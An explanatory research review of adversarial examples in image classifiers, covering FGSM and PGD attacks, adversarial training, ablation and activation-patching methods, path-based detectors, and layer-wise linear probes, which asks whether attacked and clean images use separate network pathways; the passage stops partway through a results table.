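# Whether neural networks handle adversarial and clean inputs through separate pathways

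## What would count as a separate pathway?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which changed a photograph of a panda by the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can record, too little for a person to notice. GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the result a gibbon. It is unclear whether different parts of the network process the altered photograph and clean inputs, meaning unaltered inputs from the dataset, or whether the same parts process both and compute different results. This matters in practice because an engineer could monitor or remove a separate pathway, whereas removing shared parts would make the network less accurate on ordinary images. Nearly all the evidence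 comes from image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and it may not carry over to other kinds of model.

### Networks, attacks and adversarial training

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a collection of units. A unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum $z$ through a simple function. In many image classifiers this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

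$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A ReLU acts as a gate that passes a positive sum unchanged and sets a negative sum to zero, in which case the unit contributes nothing to the next layer. In a convolutional layer, a small set of weights called a filter slides across the picture, and the map of outputs it produces is called a channel. The last layer gives each class a score, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights, written $\theta$, to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network scores the correct label $y$ of input $x$ poorly.

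An attack turns this procedure round: the weights stay fixed and the pixels move. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes for each pixel whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss, and then shifts every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

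The amount $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 means 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes both the original attack and a targeted form, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class $t$: $x' = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the large effect of such small changes to the way they add up across many inputs. For example, a unit might have 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, and each input might be allowed to change by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. If every input moves by that much in the direction that its weight favours, the unit's sum rises by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.031, or about 1.6.

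Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from random points near the original image and repeated

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{k} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and $\Pi$ moves any point that has strayed outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a loss surface that curves, where FGSM bets everything on the slope at the starting point.

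Adversarial training uses these attacks to make a network more resistant. The network trains on adversarial examples made afresh against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part of the min-max formula is a search for the most damaging perturbation $\delta$ for each image, and the outer part is a search for weights that keep the loss low despite that perturbation. Single-step adversarial training approximates the inner part with FGSM, and multi-step training uses PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and adversarial images equal weight in the loss, while the min-max formula includes only attacked images. Clean accuracy is the share of images the trained network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share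 it classifies correctly under a stated attack.

### Robust and non-robust features

A second set of terms describes the data instead of the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. A robust feature still predicts the right class after any perturbation within the budget. A non-robust feature predicts the right class on clean data, but a perturbation within the budget can reverse its prediction.

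The formal version treats both as correlations with the label. Let there be two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let each feature have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

and it is robustly useful if, for some $\gamma > 0$, the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

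Suppose an outline feature and a texture feature both equal +1 on every image of one class and −1 on every image of the other. On clean data, they predict the class equally well. If the budget lets an attacker move the outline feature by 0.1 and the texture feature by 1.5, the worst-case correlation is 0.9 for outline and −0.5 for texture, so under attack the texture feature indicates the wrong class.

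Ilyas and colleagues backed their account by training networks on relabelled adversarial images, but they concede that their definitions are looser than the intuition behind them. For example, a robust feature mixed with a useless, fragile one would count as a useful non-robust feature. Attacks may also work without such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot of one particular set of weights, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way ordinary image features are.

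The definitions of robust and non-robust features don't refer to a network's units or connections. In the formal model of Ilyas and colleagues, the classifier multiplies each feature, robust or non-robust, by a weight and adds the results into one sum. A dataset can therefore contain both kinds of feature while a network computes both with the same components.

### Three claims of rising strength

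A pathway, loosely, is the set of units and connections through which an input affects the output. Saying that clean and adversarial inputs take separate pathways can mean three things. The weakest is the activity claim, that the two kinds of input produce different patterns of activity. The dependence claim is that the network relies causally on some components to classify clean images and on others when it responds to adversarial ones, so damaging one set leaves intact the behaviour that depends on the other. The origin claim is that training also built those components separately for the two kinds of input.

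Showing that two inputs activate different units proves little about whether they take separate pathways. For example, a single unit might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$. At $x = 0.4$ the sum is −0.2, so the output is 0. At $x = 0.6$ the sum is 0.2, so the output is 0.2. If a pathway is defined as the set of units with a non-zero output, the two inputs take different pathways, even though the same unit processes both with the same weight and bias. Under this definition, any perturbation that pushes a unit's sum across zero changes the pathway, and so will the difference between two clean photographs of the same dog. Increasing $x$ from 0.6 to 0.9 quadruples the output, from 0.2 to 0.8, but doesn't change the pathway.

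Attacks can also succeed without changing any path. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then attacked it with FGSM. The model is a single weighted sum with no hidden units or gates, so every input takes the same route through it. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, still raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The result dates from 2014, but newer networks do not overturn it, because FGSM is mathematically the worst perturbation within that limit for this model. A changed path is thus neither enough to show separate machinery nor necessary for an attack to work.

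Neuroscientists have met a similar difficulty. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) observe in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* that how individual neurons respond to an input often does not explain how the system computes.

### Double dissociation

Testing the dependence claim requires an intervention such as ablation, which means switching off a component, commonly by setting its output to zero, to see which behaviour gets worse. Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain injuries, have long combined such observations into a double dissociation: damage to A impairs function 1 and leaves function 2 intact, while damage to B does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* cites the textbook example of Broca's area, where lesions impair speech production, and Wernicke's area, where they impair comprehension. In *Neural networks are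 more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) call the double dissociation the gold standard because it shows that the functions rely on separable machinery, which a difference in activity cannot show.

Applied to an adversarially trained classifier, a positive result would look like the following table. The figures are invented.

| Component switched off | Accuracy on clean images (intact network: 90%) | Accuracy on adversarial images (intact network: 60%) |
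|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 58% |
| B | 88% | 20% |

Both rows are necessary. The row for B alone could be explained by adversarial images being harder, since any damage to the network might then affect them first. The row for A rules out that explanation because the damage there affects the clean images, which are easier.

To apply this test to attacks, the adversarial images in the table have to be a fixed set, made once against the intact network. If the researcher instead ran a new, strong attack on the network without A, robust accuracy could not exceed the clean accuracy of 45%, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. But a rise in accuracy on a fixed set after an ablation is hard to interpret, because the images were made for the intact network and some may no longer cause errors after any change to it. In an ordinary network, a strong attack already brings accuracy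 close to zero, so an ablation can't lower it much further. The natural measure there is how often the network outputs the attack's target class.

A double dissociation can occur, at least in small networks. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair, and then searched for the individual weights that each addition required. In a plain feedforward network, removing the weights for the first pair cut accuracy on that pair from 100% to 20% and left the second at 94%. Removing the weights for the second pair cut its accuracy to 21% and left the first at 92%. The network had learned the same operation twice, in largely separate weights. When the two tasks used the same inputs and outputs, as clean and adversarial images do, the tasks shared more weights in the first and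 last layers.

Well-known critics dispute the inference from a double dissociation to separate modules. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), Plaut produced a double dissociation by damaging a single network that read both concrete and abstract words. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, concrete words had more semantic features and so made better use of the network's recurrent connections (those that feed activity back), while abstract words depended more on its feedforward ones. Damaging either set of connections therefore hurt one kind of word more, although neither set was a module for that kind. Clean and adversarial images could easily rely on shared parts to different degrees too, so how much performance survives the damage matters as much as which kind of image suffers more. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* adds that even in a network with a single route, some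 lesions will produce apparent dissociations by chance, at the tails of a bell curve of outcomes. Repeating the ablations on several independently trained networks, and comparing them with ablations of random sets of components of the same size, would answer that objection.

The test can also miss a real separation. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on cognitive tasks and scored how cleanly ablation separated two of them. In networks with tanh units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the score was 0.00 when they ablated individual units and 0.47 when they ablated subspaces, which are combinations of units picked out by a linear transformation. Two computations can run along different directions through the same units, so a study that ablates only units or channels and finds no division has ruled out only one form of separation.

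### Controls for an attack

An adversarial image has different pixels from its clean original, the network classifies it incorrectly, and the network assigns it to a particular wrong class. Any of these differences can change the network's internal activity, even if the network has no mechanism specific to attacks.

Random noise of equal size controls for the fact that an attack changes the pixels at all. A researcher adds $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to each pixel at random, so the noise matches an FGSM perturbation in size at every pixel and differs only in direction. In the 1,000-input unit described earlier, these shifts mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.05 instead of 1.6. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same gap in training in 2014. Their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images of handwritten digits. Training with this kind of noise reduced that only to 86.2%,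 while adversarial training of a larger version reduced it to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found, using PGD, that the loss stays far higher along the whole line between two adversarial versions of an image than at a random point within the same perturbation limit. If noise still flips as many gates as an attack does, the flipped gates reveal little about the attack. The comparison is imperfect in deeper layers, where the attack's effect grows faster than the noise's. Scaling up the noise to match the disturbance in those layers would make the comparison stricter.

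Clean images that the network misclassifies, such as a photo of a dog classified as a cat, control for error because they involve a mistake but no attack. Components that respond to both these images and adversarial ones may only reflect weak or conflicting evidence.

The most revealing comparison is perhaps with clean images of the target class. If an attack makes the network classify an image of a dog as a cat, the researcher should compare the attacked image with images of real cats as well as with the original. If the attacked image activates the same late channels as real cats do, the attack has used the ordinary cat pathway. This control works best for targeted attacks because the researcher chooses the class in advance.

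### Activation patching

Ablation removes everything a component contributes, including what has nothing to do with the attack. Activation patching, a technique that researchers developed mainly on language models, is more selective. It copies activations (the internal values that units produce) from one run of a network into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out the steps:

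1. Run the network on a source input and store its activations.
2. Run it on a second, closely similar input, but overwrite the activations of one component with the stored ones.
3. Compare the output with that of the unpatched runs, then repeat for the other components.

*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying an activation from the first prompt into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the difference in answers. A clean image and its adversarial version are an even closer pair because they differ only in the perturbation. Bereska proposed patching between such images in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024).

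Copying clean activations into the adversarial run tests whether they suffice to restore the correct class, while copying adversarial activations into the clean run tests whether the network needs the clean values to keep its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use a logic gate to show why the two tests can give different results. Suppose that component C is active only if A and B both are. Restoring A alone doesn't restore the output, since B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough, and corrupting A alone changes nothing. *PatchLens* takes an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere, but the gate example shows that the output can stay unchanged even when the patched component carries relevant information.

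Redundant components complicate both causal tests. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing two units together did more harm than the two separate removals combined. Heimersheim and Nanda describe later work on language models in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. Testing one component at a time will therefore understate the effect of a pathway that has backups.

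Patching also traces only the difference between two inputs. It may show that the attack's influence runs through a certain channel, but that channel may also carry the evidence the network uses to classify clean images. To rule this out, the researcher still has to switch the channel off and measure clean accuracy, as in the test for double dissociation.

To test the origin claim, a researcher would train two copies of a network from the same starting weights, one on clean images only and the other adversarially, and run the causal tests on both at intervals during training. If the division appears in both, adversarial training did not create it. If it appears only in the adversarially trained copy, the timing can show whether it arose together with a change in behaviour. An obvious change to check is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network under single-step adversarial training suddenly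 loses its accuracy against PGD while its accuracy against FGSM rises sharply.

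## Do attacked images activate different parts of an ordinary network?

Attacks change which units and connections contribute to the prediction of an ordinary network, meaning one trained only on clean images. Several groups have used this change to detect attacked images. By itself, the change shows only that attacked and clean images activate the network differently. Whether a study's results support a stronger claim, such as separate pathways, depends on how the study defines a path and which images it compares.

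### Comparing an image's path with its class's path

Compilers often record which sequences of steps a program runs most, a technique known as path profiling. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, applied the idea to image classifiers. Their "effective path" is a critical set of neurons and synapses (units and connections) that supplies much of the score of the predicted class. They extract it backwards:

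1. Start at the output unit of the predicted class.
2. Multiply each of its inputs by the corresponding weight and rank the products.
3. Keep the smallest set of connections whose products add up to at least a fraction $\theta$ of the unit's sum.
4. Repeat this for every unit that a kept connection comes from, back to the first layer.

With $n_p$ for the unit's sum, $n_k$ for its inputs and $w_k$ for the weights, the third step is

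$$\min |K| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{k \in K} n_k w_k \ge \theta\, n_p$$

Qiu and colleagues used $\theta = 0.5$. Suppose a class score of 2.0 is the sum of the products 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2. The two largest products together exceed half the score, 1.0, so those two connections enter the path. Negative products never enter, so an effective path includes support for the predicted class but not the evidence against it. It therefore misses part of any attack that works by suppressing the original class.

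The researchers built a path for each class by merging the paths of all its correctly classified training images. The paths of all classes combined covered 13.8% of the connections in LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, and 22.2% of those in ResNet-50, a much larger network for ImageNet photographs. Accuracy dropped as soon as the researchers switched off parts of this combined path.

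The usual measure of overlap between two such sets is the Jaccard index, the number of members they share divided by the number of members in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a clean image of a dog activates units 1 to 6, and an attacked version that the network classifies as a cat activates units 4 to 9. The two sets share three units (4, 5 and 6) out of nine, so the index is 3/9, or 0.33.

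In LeNet, the paths of two different digits had an average similarity index of about 0.5. The index was 0.6 for 5 and 8, which look alike, and averaged about 0.35 between 1 and the other digits. Much of the path therefore already differs between clean images of different classes.

The Jaccard index works poorly for comparing one image with a whole class, because the class path is far larger. An image path of 50 connections that lies entirely inside a class path of 5,000 would score 0.01. Qiu and colleagues instead measured the share of the image's connections that also belong to the path of the predicted class, which would be 1 in this example. For clean digits that LeNet had not trained on, the share was almost always 1. For attacked digits it was mostly lower, ranging from about 0.7 to 1. Much of that overlap may come from connections that all digits use. If two class paths are equal in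 size and have a Jaccard index of 0.5, each contains two thirds of the other's connections.

The researchers also extracted a second path for each image, starting from the class with the second-highest score. Here the pattern reversed, and attacked images matched their second class better than clean images matched theirs, because an attacked image's second class is often its original one. The attack moved the original class down a place but left many of the connections that support it active.

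A detector can combine the two measurements by treating an image as suspicious if it matches its first class poorly and its second class well. Qiu and colleagues reported its success as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Against five untargeted attacks, including FGSM and a many-step version of it, a simple linear detector achieved the following:

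| Network | Images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | MNIST handwritten digits | 0.91–0.95 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet photographs | 0.82–0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | 0.82–0.89 |

In AlexNet, detection of nearly every attack stopped improving once the path covered the last three layers. These layers are so close to the final decision that the detector may partly be measuring how strongly the network supports two classes at once.

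Whether clean and attacked images appear to take different paths also depends on how a path is defined. An earlier method, published by Wang, Su and colleagues in 2018, learns a gate for each channel and treats the gate values as the path. When Qiu and colleagues plotted both measures for AlexNet, clean images and untargeted attacks almost coincided under the channel gates but partly separated under effective-path similarity.

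### Components that clean images barely use

Engineers can often remove most of a network's weights after training without losing clean accuracy. Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, took this as a clue to where attacks succeed. They proposed that clean inputs concentrate on a few strong connections, or "highway edges", while adversarial ones spread over "under-optimized edges", which training has barely developed. An edge counts as under-optimized if its weight grew little in size during training:

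$$|W^{\text{trained}}| - |W^{\text{initial}}| < \text{threshold}$$

A weight that went from 0.10 to 0.08 would qualify, but one that went from 0.02 to 0.50 would not. The threshold kept the lowest 2.5% of connections in a LeNet for digits and the lowest 30% in the last layers of a ResNet for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes.

For each image, the flow along a connection is the size of the sending unit's output times the weight. Goibert and colleagues started from an empty graph and added connections in order, from the largest flow to the smallest. They recorded the flow at which each cluster of connected units appeared and the flow at which it merged into an older cluster. The list of these values is called a persistence diagram. For example, if connections with flows of 5 and 4 each join a separate pair of units, and a connection with a flow of 1 joins the two pairs,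 then the second cluster appears at 4 and ends at 1. The first cluster appears at 5 and never ends.

In LeNet, the diagram had a visibly different number of points for clean digits than for digits attacked with PGD. For harder cases, the researchers built a detector trained only on clean images. On a ResNet for photographed house numbers, it reached an AUC of 0.873 against PGD with a budget of 0.01, compared with 0.776 for an older method. On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, it could barely distinguish clean images from those produced by two subtler attacks.

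This study compares the same edges for every input, despite the talk of different paths. The list of under-optimized edges depends only on the network, and clean and attacked images differ in the flow along those edges. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, under-optimized edges gave better detection than well-optimized ones. This shows where the difference in flow is easiest to see, but not that flow through those edges causes the error.

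Goibert and colleagues came closer to a causal test by removing under-optimized edges from LeNet and attacking the pruned networks with PGD. They concluded only that some pruning, such as 67%, might help robustness. If attacks depended entirely on these edges, removing them should have had a much clearer effect. They expect that attacks on a pruned network could still exploit useful but non-robust features.

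They also prove a result that gives a reason to expect shared paths. In a ReLU network, the sensitivity of the score $g_k$ of class $k$ to pixel $x_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{\alpha} W(\alpha)$$

where the sum runs over every active path $\alpha$ from the pixel to the output unit of that class, and $W(\alpha)$ is the product of the weights along the path. If a pixel has two active paths, one with weights 2 and 0.5 and the other with weights −1 and 0.3, its sensitivity is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. Weak paths can matter through sheer number, since a hundred paths worth 0.01 each contribute as much as one path worth 1.

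FGSM computes its gradient from these sensitivities on the clean image. A perturbation therefore affects the output only through paths that are already open for the clean image, unless it is large enough to flip some ReLU gates. Goibert and colleagues conclude from the formula that a network with fewer active paths should be harder to attack.

More recent work looked for a signature in directions of activity instead of individual connections. Rezaei (2026), in *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, a master's thesis, used singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how strongly a layer's weights amplify them. If $\alpha_i(x)$ is an image's activity along direction $i$ of $d$, the "tail energy" is the activity along the 100 weakest directions:

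$$E_{\text{tail}}(x) = \sum_{i=d-99}^{d} \alpha_i(x)^2$$

Rezaei tested four attacks on two standard Wide ResNets. In the larger one, each attack fooled the network in more than 99.7% of cases, but the tail energy in a middle layer detected only two of them well:

| Attack | How it works | AUC in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-T | PGD with automatic step sizes, aimed at chosen classes | 0.990 |
| APGD-CE | PGD with automatic step sizes, untargeted | 0.911 |
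| FAB-T | Searches for the smallest perturbation that works | 0.564 |
| Square | Random search without gradients | 0.528 |

The last two attacks fooled the network almost every time but had almost no effect in the weak directions, so an attack can succeed without high tail energy. In 2019, Qiu and colleagues reported that all the attacks they compared lowered path similarity in nearly the same way. Rezaei used a different measure, but the result shows that a signature of some attacks may not be a signature of all. The tail-energy signal also largely disappeared in an adversarially trained network.

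### Movement towards the target class

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, built a visual tool that compares the path of an attacked image with those of its clean original and of a real image from the target class. Their "datapath" is the smallest set of feature maps (channels) that preserves the network's prediction when the rest no longer contribute:

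$$F_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{F_s \subseteq F} \left(p(x) - p(x; F_s)\right)^2 + \lambda |F_s|$$

$p(x)$ is the full network's prediction, $p(x; F_s)$ is the prediction from the subset $F_s$ alone, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each extra channel. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives every channel a value between 0 and 1 and adjusts these values by gradient descent.

The tool's main example is a photograph of a panda's head that ResNet-101 classified as a guenon monkey after an attack. The datapaths of the clean and attacked pandas diverged at an early layer, and the attacked panda's datapath later merged with that of a real guenon. An expert in adversarial attacks traced the individual channels. A channel that detects black-and-white boundaries did not respond to the outline of the panda's ear, so a later channel did not detect the ear. A channel that detects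 animal eyes responded to a patch in the top right corner, and a channel that detects monkey faces then responded to the same region.

In the second, similar example, the network classified a photograph of a cannon as a racket. It failed to detect the wheel, while a channel for nets responded to streaks on the ground and a channel for racket throats responded to the gun mount. In both examples, the channels behind the wrong answer appear to be ones the network uses for real monkeys and rackets.

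These examples may not be typical. The expert chose the two attacked images, and for the panda the researchers used whichever of ten guenon photographs had the most similar datapath. Cao and colleagues also ran a larger test on 100 ImageNet classes. They counted a case as diverging and merging only if the attacked datapath kept moving away from the original and towards the target class throughout the last eight layers. When they compared each attacked image with the most similar target image, about 4% of cases met this criterion. The panda example is therefore not the norm by this measure, though the criterion is strict and some datapaths may merge less regularly.

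Another difficulty is that an image's datapath isn't unique. In a small network for CIFAR-10, the researchers extracted two nearly equally good datapaths for the same image of a deer. Each included a different channel for detecting a deer's head. Comparing one datapath per image can therefore exaggerate the difference between two images. To reduce this problem, Cao and colleagues added a penalty that favours channels already present in the other datapaths, so the overlap they report partly reflects that preference.

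Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, instead traced paths forwards from individual pixels through VGG-16, a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 83% accuracy. They defined a pathway as all the paths from one pixel to a channel that aren't blocked by a closed ReLU gate or a pooling layer. For each of 5,696 channels across 18 layers, they recorded the share of the image's pixels whose largest pathways lead to that channel.

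This measure only loosely reflects what the network computes, because the algorithm adds 1 to every weight. For example, weights of −0.05 and +0.05 become 0.95 and 1.05, so a connection that inhibits a channel counts almost as much as one that excites it.

In one example, FGSM made the network label a deer as an "airplane". The attacked image's pathways gradually moved away from those of the original deer and towards those of a real airplane. But when Lyu and colleagues compared 400 groups of images, they found that attacked images were farther from real images of the target class than the unaltered originals were, even though the network gave the attacked and target images the same label. The distance combines all 18 layers, so it could hide a move towards the target class in the later layers. Still, the deer example can't be treated as typical of attacked images.

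### A separate route or the target class's ordinary one

These results could be explained in two ways. An attack may cause the wrong answer by activating components that are mostly inactive on clean images. Or it may activate the network's usual pathway for the target class, which then works as it does for real images of that class.

The Jaccard index doesn't distinguish between an attacked image that uses another class's ordinary route and one that uses components no clean image uses. In the earlier example, the clean dog image activated units 1 to 6 and the attacked one activated units 4 to 9, so the index is 0.33 regardless of which units other images activate. If real cats activate units 5 to 12, then five of the six units in the attacked set belong to the ordinary cat route, and unit 4 is left over from the dog route. If no clean image activates units 7, 8 and 9, the attack has components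 of its own.

The findings of Qiu and colleagues fit a mixture of two ordinary routes fairly well. If an attack makes a network classify a dog as a cat, a mixed path would match the cat class less closely than a real cat's path does, and the path for the network's second choice would match the dog class unusually well. Qiu and colleagues observed both patterns. They describe attacks as altering the "normally inactive path", but a connection that is inactive for cats may be normal for dogs. It would help to know whether the connections outside the cat path belong to the dog path, a third class's path, or no class's path.

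The controls from the first section narrow the possibilities only a little, because most of these studies ran few of them:

| Study | Random noise of equal size | Misclassified clean images | Clean images of the target class | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | No, only images made entirely of noise | Not separately | Yes, as a class path | Switched off parts of the merged path |
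| Goibert and colleagues | No, only noisy points on a circle | No | Not separately, except in a toy example | Pruned LeNet |
| Cao and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Kept the prediction using the datapath alone |
| Lyu and colleagues | No | Partly, with rotated and cropped images | Yes | No |

The most serious gap is the missing noise control. Goibert and colleagues argue that persistence diagrams are stable under random noise, but they illustrate this with points scattered around a circle, not with noisy photographs passing through a network. Qiu and colleagues' detector also picked out images of pure noise, with an AUC of 0.91 on AlexNet. Low path similarity may therefore indicate an unusual input, whether or not it was attacked.

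The rotated images are the closest available control for misclassification without an attack. Lyu and colleagues looked at 297 groups that included an image whose predicted class changed when they rotated it. The rotated images' pathways remained closer to those of the original images than to those of real images from the new class. Since a network can misclassify an image in this way without an attack, the large distance between attacked images and real target images is weak evidence for a special adversarial mechanism.

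None of these studies included the double-dissociation test that the dependence claim requires. Even the pruning experiment does not qualify, because the method it follows involves retraining the network after each round of pruning.

### When the attacker also targets the detector

A successful detector would be better evidence for a separate route if attacks could not avoid leaving the signature. An attacker who knows how the detector works can test this by searching for a perturbation that fools the classifier while keeping the detector's score low:

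$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - c\, D(x+\delta)$$

Here $D$ is the score that marks an image as suspicious, and $c$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. If such perturbations are easy to find, the signature is a side effect of certain attacks, but if even a determined attacker rarely finds them, the signature is probably tied to the error itself.

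Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Goibert and colleagues ran this test, as their attacks targeted only the classifier. Goibert and colleagues also tested the Boundary attack, which uses the classifier's predictions instead of its gradients, and attacks created against a different network. Their detector's success on both suggests that it doesn't depend on gradients misleading the attacker, but neither kind of attack was designed to lower the detector's score.

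The failures of earlier detectors are a reason for caution. Qiu and colleagues note that a slightly larger perturbation defeated MagNet, a 2017 detector. Goibert and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.

Extracting an effective path involves ranking connections and cutting off the list at a threshold, so the result changes in jumps and gives an attacker no useful gradient. An attacker could probably get around this by closely matching the activations of a real target-class image in the last few layers, since similar activations would produce a similar path. For AlexNet, matching three layers might be enough, because the detector gains little from the others.

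Tail energy is easier to attack because it is a smooth sum of squares, which the attacker can add directly to the objective. Some attacks evade detection even without this added term. Rezaei's single-layer detector, with a threshold that rejected about 2% of clean images, reduced the success rate of APGD-T on the larger network from 100% to 14%. But FAB-T and Square, which were not designed to evade the detector, still succeeded about 98% of the time.

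## At which layer does the original class lose?

When an attack makes a network classify a dog as a cat, the evidence for "dog" may disappear well before the output layer. To find where this happens, researchers check which class the activations support at each layer. In an experiment on the image classifier ResNet152, the original class stayed ahead until the last few layers. This result doesn't show whether the network was still using the evidence for that class, and testing that requires an intervention.

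### Reading the class from a single layer

The usual tool is a linear readout, also known as a linear probe. A researcher freezes the network, records the activations $h_\ell(x)$ of layer $\ell$ on many labelled images, and trains one additional layer to predict the label from them:

$$z_\ell = W_\ell\, h_\ell(x) + b_\ell$$

The vector $z_\ell$ holds one score per class. If the probe gives "dog" the highest score for an attacked image of a dog, that layer's activations still contain enough information to identify the dog. The probe has no effect on the network.

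Even without an attack, classes are harder to separate in early layers than in later ones. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio, who found this by training a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer of convolutional networks. A fair test therefore compares each probe's accuracy on attacked images with its accuracy on clean ones.

The result also depends on how powerful the probe is. Some researchers prefer linear probes because their accuracy depends more on the layer than on the probe, while others object that a weak probe misses information. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) compared linear probes with small networks that had one hidden layer of 512 units. The small networks classified CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images more accurately, especially from the third-to-last layer. If a linear probe fails on an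 attacked image, the layer may still encode the original class in a form the probe can't extract.

### The ResNet152 experiments

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, finetuned a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10 images. They then trained a linear probe on each layer and attacked 128 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They designed the attack only to change the network's final classification.

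On clean images, the probes' accuracy rose from layer to layer. On attacked images, it was only slightly lower than on clean ones, except in the very last layers. The average probability of the attack's target class also stayed low until those layers. The researchers plot the results for each layer without listing the values, so the pattern is clearer than the exact size of the drop.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan next attacked the probes at layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53, using 512 images. Accuracy at the attacked layer fell to 0% each time, but most of the damage was limited to layers at a similar depth. They describe a rough division into early, middle and late layers, where attacking one group has little effect on the other two. A 2024 workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, reports the same two effects in ResNet152 models finetuned on CIFAR-10. Its title is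 slightly too strong, since the probes fail in several of the last layers.

The attacks on single layers also expose a weakness of the probes. An attack that ruins the layer-10 probe leaves most final classifications correct, even though everything that reaches the output has passed through layer 10. The later layers must therefore extract the right class from activations that the probe misclassifies. The probe and the network rely on partly different information, so a probe can also be right when the network is wrong.

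### Other networks and other measures

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, found a weaker form of the effect without training probes. They averaged the activations of each class's training images at each residual block (a small group of layers), then assigned a test image to the class whose average was most similar to the image's activations.

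The researchers attacked two smaller networks on CIFAR-10 with an automatic version of PGD and a budget of 8/255. A detector first sorted the images. Those it flagged as attacked were classified by a vote of selected middle blocks, and the rest by the network's own output. Accuracy on attacked images was as follows:

| Source of the prediction for flagged images | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
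| Network's own output, for all images | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Blocks 2 and 3 | 37.2% | 37.9% |
| Blocks 2 and 4 | 36.3% | 38.5% |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 43.0% | 45.1% |
| Blocks 2, 3 and 4 | 44.2% | 46.1% |

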